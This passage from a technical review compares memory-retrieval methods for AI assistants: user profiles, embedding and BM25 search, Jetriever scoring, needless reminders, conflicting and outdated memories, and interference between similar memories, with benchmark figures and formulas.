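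The direct questions share a topic with the stored fact but may use different words, so they give a rough idea of how much wording matters by itself. Plain search led to a correct answer on 92.0% of them with MiniLM and 53.6% with BM25. Both passed 9.6% of the indirect requests. Embeddings thus seem to handle many differences in wording but not differences in topic. The comparison is imperfect because the filter applied only to the indirect requests.

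### A profile that is always in view

Li and colleagues tested whether the model would use the facts if no search was needed to find them. They replaced the memory store with a single text file, a profile that GPT-5-mini rewrote after every conversation and that was limited to 200 lines and 25,000 bytes. They included the whole file in the prompt with each request.

| Setup | Correct when asked directly | Indirect request passed |
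|---|---|---|
| Best retrieval setup | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| 200-line profile | 98.4% | 68.8% |
| Only the needed fact in the prompt | – | 84.0% |

The profile closed most of the gap. Li and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not a design to copy, and they note that the lack of search is not its only difference from the other systems. GPT-5-mini wrote the profile, while most of the other systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their memories.

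The instructions for the profile also suited the test. GPT-5-mini was told to keep a fact only if it would change the assistant's advice, or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user. These criteria closely match InMind's tasks, many of which involve allergies, medicines and safety. A profile would probably do worse on facts that seemed trivial when the user mentioned them.

A user profile helps only if the right facts get into it. MemoryOS also puts a user profile in every prompt, but with the larger embedding, the needed fact reached the model in only 7.2% of the tasks.

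One drawback is size. At about four bytes per token, a full profile adds roughly 6,000 tokens to every request, most of them irrelevant. With one fact per line, the file holds 200 facts, after which each new fact must replace an old one. The test covered 47 conversations, so it doesn't show how well a profile would work over several years.

A model can also ignore a fact that is in its context. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini all of a user's earlier messages. The model answered 78.8% of direct questions about them but used only 7.9% of the same facts in its natural replies. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PersistBench* that other models bring up memories unrelated to the request.

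The profile's other main drawback is privacy, because it exposes everything in it to the model on every request, while a search exposes only a few facts at a time. *InferPriv* (2026) describes how this can harm the user even if the assistant never states a secret. When the assistant writes to someone else, it may accommodate a sensitive fact in a way that lets the recipient guess it. For example, asking a restaurant for an alcohol-free dessert could suggest that the user is pregnant or recovering from an addiction.

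### Choosing which memories stay in view

A system can keep the most important facts in a profile and the rest in a searchable store. Li and colleagues call the choice between the two routing and regard it as the main open problem. Current systems often choose by how recent a memory is or how often it comes up. A nut allergy that the user mentioned once, months ago, would rank low on both.

Choosing memories by how useful they have been may not help either. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) cites evidence that this method tends to drop constraints, such as things the user must avoid. The paper's system uses importance to rank memories but never to delete them.

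Some products already keep notes in the model's context at all times. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes for itself and loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of them at the start of every session, almost the same limits as InMind's profile. ChatGPT lets the user choose some of what it keeps. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends saved memories for anything the user wants ChatGPT to "always keep in mind", such as dietary preferences. But saved memories go out of date, so OpenAI added a background process that uses past chats to update what ChatGPT remembers.

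*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) notes that a written profile lets users see and correct what the system has inferred about them, which is harder with a collection of vectors.

A system can also prepare for later requests when it writes the memory. *ProMemAgent* (2026) stores each event with cues that describe when it may become relevant. The cue for a nut allergy could mention baking and desserts, which would make the record much easier to find when the user asks about macarons. The system still has to guess the future situation, but it can start from a fact it already knows, while A-RAG has to start from the request and guess an unknown fact.

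### Scoring every memory

Another option is to keep the search but replace the similarity score. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with InMind, uses a decision model called Jev to score every stored memory. The score is the estimated probability that the memory contains personal information needed to answer the request, including indirectly relevant information. Jetriever then gives the five highest-scoring memories to the answering model.

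For each of the 125 tasks, the store held 241 exchanges between user and assistant, one of which contained the needed fact. The table shows how often each method ranked that exchange first or in the top five. BM25 and MiniLM searched only the user's messages, which slightly improved their results.

| Method | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| MiniLM | 0.0% | 2.4% |
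| BM25 | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Jetriever | 84.8% | 92.0% |

MiniLM did about as well as random order, as expected after the filter. In one task, a user with high blood pressure, for whom some common decongestants are unsafe, asks about cold medicine. Jetriever ranked the needed exchange first, MiniLM 54th and BM25 178th. A re-ranker that received only the top 20 results from MiniLM or BM25 could not have recovered it.

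With Jetriever's top five exchanges, GPT-5-mini passed 76.0% of the tasks, compared with 68.8% with the profile. Li, Du and colleagues blamed the original InMind results on choosing memories by search after the request arrives. Jetriever also chooses them this way and works well, so the main weakness appears to be the similarity score rather than this design.

Jev and Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, each put the needed exchange in the top 50 in 18 of 20 tasks. Laya, a much smaller decision model, did so in only six, probably because it has less world knowledge. Jev ranked the exchange first in 17 tasks, while Qwen did so in only eight. The *Jetriever* paper attributes this advantage to Jev's training, which rewards accurate probabilities. But the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

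Jetriever's cost grows in proportion to the number of memories. Scoring 241 exchanges cost $0.0083 per request, so scoring 10,000 would cost about $0.35 at the same rate. Filtering them first with BM25 or embeddings would be cheaper, but it would discard many of the memories that Jetriever is meant to find.

### Needless warnings

InMind rewards the right warning but doesn't penalize unnecessary ones. An assistant that mentioned every allergy, pet and medical condition in every answer could score well despite being very annoying to use.

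The risk of needless reminders grows with the store, because every irrelevant memory is another chance for a false match. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, studied assistants that speak up when their best-matching memory scores above a threshold. Suppose none of the $N$ stored memories is relevant and their scores are independent. To keep the chance of a needless reminder at $\alpha$, the chance that any single memory passes the threshold must be

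$$p=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

To keep the chance of a needless reminder at 5%, the false-alarm rate per memory, $p$, must be about 1 in 160 with 8 memories, 1 in 4,700 with 241 and 1 in 40,000 with 2,048. A stricter threshold lowers $p$ but also blocks more of the memories that the user needs. If the threshold stays the same, false alarms become more likely as memories are added. In Chen and Wang's tests, similarity thresholds that gave 5% false alarms with 8 memories gave 84% to 100% with 2,048.

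They also prove that a language model can't fully avoid this trade-off by reading every memory. If the needed memory is equally likely to be anywhere in the store, the model must distinguish relevant memories from irrelevant ones more sharply as the store grows.

Jetriever always passes five exchanges to the answering model instead of setting a threshold, so the model has to decide whether any of them is worth mentioning. To test that decision, InMind would need requests that no stored fact should affect, such as when a user with a nut allergy asks for a lemonade recipe.

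## Agent memory: misleading, conflicting and lost memories

InMind tests only for missed memories. Taken together, the results on sentence inference, search and long contexts suggest three broader predictions about agent memory:

1. Systems will retrieve irrelevant memories that share words with the request.
2. They will miss needed memories that use other words.
3. Both errors will become more common as the store grows.

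### Similar facts about other people

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, simulated four years of conversations for 12 invented users, with an average of 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens per user. The conversations contain three kinds of conflict:

- The user's situation changes, for example because they move, and both the old and the new fact remain in the history.
- A later remark wrongly contradicts a permanent fact, such as the user's birthplace.
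- Two preferences apply under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

Shared words rarely help resolve conflicts between memories. If a user moves from Boston to Denver, "I live in Boston" and "I live in Denver" match the question "Where do I live?" equally well.

Tao and colleagues also added distractors, similar facts about other people in the user's life. Without these, all six memory systems tested answered more questions correctly and retrieved the right memory more often. This supports the prediction about irrelevant memories, but the distractors resembled the needed facts in topic as well as wording. The systems still differed a lot without distractors, so they were only part of the problem.

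LangMem sometimes retrieved the right memory and still answered incorrectly. For questions about changed situations, it had the current fact among its top three memories 78% of the time but answered only 50% of them correctly.

### Old answers that no longer apply

A memory about the right subject can also mislead a model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) stored correct answers to earlier questions and then asked new ones. Some new questions had the same answer as an earlier question, while others repeated much of the earlier information but needed a different answer. The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on one of their three benchmarks.

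| Memory system | Stored answer still applies | Stored answer no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| MemGPT | 80.9% | 65.7% |
| A-Mem | 82.6% | 61.2% |
| Mem0 | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| Graphiti | 87.4% | 58.3% |

Graphiti helped most when the stored answer applied and did the most harm when it didn't, while MemGPT had the smallest effect in both cases. This suggests that reliance on memory causes both the gains and the losses.

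Tang and colleagues then measured the Jaccard similarity between each question and the retrieved memory. Cases where memory turned a right answer into a wrong one were concentrated at intermediate overlap. In a controlled test, they varied how much of the memory's information the question repeated, and the harm again peaked in the middle. The memory had little influence when overlap was low, and the harm disappeared when overlap was high. But at high overlap the question was nearly identical to the stored one, so the old answer was valid again. The test therefore can't separate the effect of shared information from that of the memory becoming applicable.

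### Asking less directly

To test the prediction about missed memories, Tao and colleagues reworded their questions to avoid naming the fact each one was about, without changing the histories or correct answers. The figures are averages across the three kinds of conflict.

| Memory system | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reworded | Memory in top three, direct | Memory in top three, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
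| MemOS | 55.4% | 53.2% | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| Letta | 48.7% | 47.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| A-Mem | 44.5% | 42.0% | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Mem0 | 36.1% | 34.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Memobase | 35.5% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 46.8% |
| LangMem | 28.2% | 25.9% | 43.5% | 41.3% |

All six systems did worse, as predicted, but accuracy fell by only 1 to 2.5 points. Tao and colleagues did not measure how many words the reworded questions still shared with the memories. The questions also kept their topic, which embeddings can often match without shared words.

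### Reminders that nobody asked for

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also removes the shared topic. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and later says they have arrived. A good assistant would remind them about the cello without being asked.

In three of the benchmark's five categories, over 94% of the pairs of early fact and later message share no content words (words of at least four letters that aren't very common). Embeddings barely link them either. In the deadline category, for example, the early fact's average cosine similarity was 0.464 with the later message and 0.473 with unrelated parts of the conversation.

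A category about the user's own rules serves as a contrast, because the later message usually repeats words from the rule. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder with the whole conversation in its input.

| Category | Pairs with no shared content words | Short conversations (about 2,500 tokens) | Long conversations (40,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own rules | 5% | 96.2% | 90.2% |
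| Interrupted tasks | Over 94% | 96.4% | 73.2% |
| Deadlines | Over 94% | 58.7% | 25.9% |
| Changes of state, such as the cello | Over 94% | 57.4% | 31.5% |

In short conversations, GPT-4.1 did as well on interrupted tasks as on rules, so it could make the connection without shared words. In long conversations, its performance held up best on rules, the same pattern as on NoLiMa. But the categories also differ in other ways, such as how obvious it is that a reminder would be useful.

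Another experiment suggests that shared words matter less than that table implies. Zhang and colleagues added a general request to the early message, asking the assistant to speak up if the user seemed to forget. The request gave no hint of the later situation, yet in short conversations GPT-4.1's score on changes of state rose from 57.4% to 100%. Much of the original failure therefore occurred because the model did not treat the fact as something to act on.

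A memory system has to find the fact first. Zhang and colleagues tested several setups on the short conversations, all with GPT-4.1 writing the answers:

| Setup | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, but the user also asks for something else | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the input | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Embedding search for six turns | 68.9% | 27.9% | 62.6% |
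| Mem0 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| A-MEM | 51.0% | 23.0% | 56.4% |
| Simplified Letta, with some facts always in view | 75.2% | 53.9% | 54.7% |

Embedding search lost only a few points when a reminder was needed, probably because the conversations averaged 16 turns and the search returned six of them. Like InMind's profile, Letta's always-visible facts helped, especially when the model also had another request to handle. But Letta did worst when no reminder was needed. GPT-5.2, a larger model, had the same weakness. With high reasoning effort, it gave 98.2% of the needed reminders but correctly handled only 43.9% of the cases that needed none.

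### The same procedure with different objects

Agents also store records of how they did things. An agent that once washed an apple and put it in a cabinet could reuse those steps to wash a salt shaker and put it in a drawer. Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, tested whether search methods find such records in a simulated household.

Of the record-task pairs that GPT-5 judged highly relevant, 45% had a Jaccard similarity below 0.05. This is partly because the records are long, which lowers Jaccard similarity. The next table is better evidence that wording matters. It gives mean average precision for 18 tasks with familiar objects and 18 with objects that appear in none of the stored records.

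| Search method | Familiar objects | New objects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.815 | 0.469 | 42.5% |
| Embeddings of the actions | 0.756 | 0.488 | 35.5% |
| Embeddings of the actions, task details and a summary | 0.844 | 0.592 | 29.9% |
| Embeddings of summaries that name no objects | 0.754 | 0.671 | 11.0% |

BM25's performance dropped the most, as expected, but embeddings of the actions did nearly as badly. The best method on new objects used summaries in which GPT-5 had replaced the objects with general descriptions, such as "retrieve target item". These summaries are a practical way to reduce missed matches, and they require one model call per stored record.

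The tasks with new objects had fewer relevant records in some cases, which probably explains part of every drop but not the large differences between methods. The relevance labels are a bigger problem because GPT-5 agreed poorly with human annotators on 200 pairs (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, so the best method may have benefited from summaries and labels that reflected the same notion of similarity.

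### Does a larger store cause more errors?

When Tao and colleagues added unrelated exchanges to their users' histories, all six systems retrieved and answered less accurately. This effect can be large. In TriggerBench, embedding search over 40,000 tokens of conversation led to only 38.5% of the needed reminders, down from 68.9%. The model still received just six turns, so the search probably caused the drop, not the difficulty of reading a longer input.

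Krishnan, by contrast, found that mean average precision was higher with a larger store, at 0.79 with 336 records and 0.64 with 78. The comparison is weak because the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but the direction is plausible. The larger store contained more examples of each procedure, so the search had more chances to find a good one. In MemConflict and TriggerBench, the added text was irrelevant and the needed fact still appeared only once. Store size therefore predicts errors poorly unless we also know how many of the memories are useful.

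Keeping every conversation turn also has an advantage over summarizing. In *AgentMemBench* (2026), embedding search over all turns was the only strategy that still found the right session in long histories, but it used about 25 times as much memory as the smallest alternatives.

### A test in which every failure was a deletion

*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, October 2026) offers the strongest evidence against the predictions. An agent received ten facts in a row but could keep only the latest five. For each question, it ranked those five by word overlap and used the top three. The needed fact was missing from the top three for 319 of 600 questions. In all 319 cases the agent had already deleted it, so irrelevant facts never displaced a needed fact that was still stored.

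The wording of the questions largely explains why embeddings and even a perfect selector did no better than word overlap. Every fact has the form "The *slot* is *value*", and every question has the form "What is the *slot*?" No two facts in a sequence have the same slot, so each question shares its key word with exactly one fact. If the store contains that fact, word overlap must rank it first, and no other method can improve on that.

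Huang repeated the test with 300 real questions from SQuAD. The store now held sentences from the relevant paragraph mixed with sentences from unrelated ones. When the agent kept all ten sentences, word overlap put the needed one in the top three for 91.7% of questions, and embeddings did so for 97.7%. Search errors had reappeared, though they were still rare in such a small store. When the agent could keep only five sentences, word overlap missed the needed one for 145 questions. In 140 of these cases, it had been deleted.

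Huang expects search to matter more when questions paraphrase the facts or overlap with several of them. But the study also shows that no search can find a fact that is no longer stored. In MemConflict, most wrong answers occurred when the right memory was not among those retrieved. Some of the missing memories may never have been stored in a usable form, so we can't blame all of the errors on search.

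Comparisons between memory systems can hide the same problem. When Huang compared a system that kept everything and searched by word overlap with one that kept and used only recent facts, the first scored 68.7 points higher. When both systems had the same five facts available, better search added only 15.5 points.

### Interference between similar meanings

If word matching causes false matches, searching by meaning might seem to be the solution. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, argue that it brings a different kind of interference. Related memories have similar embeddings, so each new memory may land close enough to an old one to be retrieved in its place. In their model, the chance that an old memory remains retrievable at time $t$ is

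$$R(t)=e^{-\mu\,\Lambda(t)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that a new memory lands close enough to the old one to compete with it, and $\Lambda(t)$ is the expected number of memories added by time $t$. If $\mu$ is 1 in 10,000, the old memory has a 90% chance of still being retrievable after 1,000 new memories, a 37% chance after 10,000, and a chance below 1% after 50,000.

The result assumes that the system ranks memories by a similarity score between vectors, such as the cosine, and that new memories keep arriving without limit. It also assumes that the embeddings around any memory vary in a limited number of directions, which ensures that $\mu$ is never zero. The formula counts a memory as lost once a single competitor lands nearby, but a system that returns ten memories could still return the right one with nine competitors nearby. That would delay the loss, but unlimited growth would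 still eventually cause it.

A second result is that a system can accept text it never stored. Suppose three stored memories score 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 for a request, and another text's vector is the exact average of their vectors. That text scores 0.84, so any threshold low enough to accept all three memories accepts it too. Barman and colleagues tested this with word lists from psychology, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", which lead many people to remember "sleep" although it wasn't on the list. At a threshold that rejected every unrelated word, an embedding model accepted 58% of these missing words.

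In their forgetting experiments, they added noise to the queries and gave older memories lower scores. Without competitors, there was almost no forgetting. With 10,000 competitors, accuracy fell by about a quarter each time a memory's age doubled. They had tuned one setting to match a result from an earlier paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), so the exact rate means little, but the difference between having competitors and having none supports their explanation. In the earlier paper, retrieval with the small MiniLM model failed completely once each fact had 20 or more competitors from the same Wikipedia article.

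BM25 showed neither forgetting nor false recall in these tests, but its results agreed with embedding search on only 15.5% of queries. Barman and colleagues conclude that it avoids interference by giving up usefulness. That conclusion is too strong, because disagreeing with an embedding model isn't always a mistake. The word lists also couldn't expose BM25's weakness, since "sleep" is related in meaning to the stored words but isn't spelled like any of them. A list of passages like the vineyard one would easily have misled BM25.

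Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves some interference must occur, but not that it will be large. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that check retrieved memories against an exact record. Still, it gives a good reason to expect that replacing keywords with embeddings will change which false matches occur without eliminating them.

### Combining keyword and vector search

Since the two methods make different mistakes, many systems use both. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) reports that adding BM25 to an embedding search raised the F1 score on LongMemEval from 36.5% to 44.2%. The gains came mainly from questions that shared names, places or job titles with the needed memory. In *MemPro* (2026), removing BM25 cut accuracy on LoCoMo, another test of conversational memory, from 84.9% to 72.3%, while removing embeddings cut it only to 82.6%.

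Other results for combining BM25 with embeddings are weaker. In *AgentIR* (2026), BM25 alone found the right LongMemEval sessions slightly more often than embeddings alone, and the best way to combine them varied with the type of question. On 100 questions in *MEMTIER* (2026), the combination scored three points higher than BM25 overall but 12.5 points lower on facts that had changed, though differences this size could be chance with so few questions. The system in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) beat its strongest competitor even with only one search method, so most of its advantage came from how it stored and read memories.

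LongMemEval and LoCoMo mostly ask directly about things said in earlier conversations, which favors keywords. A combined search may do much less for indirect requests. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each memory $m$ the score

$$\text{RRF}(m)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+r_i(m)}$$

where $r_i(m)$ is the memory's rank in search $i$. A memory ranked 20th by both searches scores 0.025, while one ranked first by one search and 100th by the other scores 0.023. The method therefore rewards agreement, and a needed memory that both searches rank low will stay low.

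### Using word matches to decide which memories compete

*Context-Triggered Associative Retrieval through Lexical Conditioning* (Wang, November 2026) uses word matches in the opposite way. In one example, six households arrive at once at a food pantry with only one attendant. A useful memory describes a theater that gave people different times to collect their coats. A memory about the pantry's donation paperwork shares more words with the situation but doesn't help.

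Wang's method first splits the memories by their BM25 scores. It gives priority to those with low scores and uses embeddings to rank them, so the theater memory is no longer ranked against the paperwork. In a test with 24 relevant pairs of situation and memory, the method found 21, while embeddings alone and reciprocal rank fusion found none.

The test strongly favored the method because none of the relevant memories had a high BM25 score. Choosing at random from the low-scoring group would have found about 13 of the 24, so more than half the gain came from excluding the high-scoring memories. In a larger library with 50 relevant pairs, the method found 13 and missed all six with high word overlap. BM25 found five of those six but none of the other 44. Wang suggests running both searches side by side but did not test this. The evidence comes from only four invented situations, and one language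 model wrote and reviewed most of the texts.

### Filtering what the search returns

When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum cosine similarity for memories from 0 to 0.6, cases in which models wrongly brought in memories from an unrelated part of the user's life fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories was a better compromise. It reduced wrong uses of unrelated memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful ones only from 19% to 27%.

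Another option is to retrieve more memories and let the answering model filter them. In *Memanto* (2026), increasing the number of retrieved memories from 10 to 100 improved results on LongMemEval by 28.4 points, compared with 2.2 points from better prompts. For direct questions, including the needed memory evidently helped more than the extra distractors hurt.

Tang and colleagues' system, MemTrim, removes parts of a memory instead of all of it. It breaks each memory into separate facts, compares them with the new request, deletes those that the request repeats or contradicts, and keeps those that add something. If the stored answer was based on a contradicted fact, MemTrim deletes the answer too. For example, if a memory gives a company's founding year as 2016 and the new request gives it as 2017, the model receives neither the old year nor any answer that depended on it. Tang and colleagues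 report that this reduces errors caused by outdated answers while preserving the benefit of memories that still apply. MemTrim requires no retraining, but it works only if the software can detect when differently worded statements are about the same fact.
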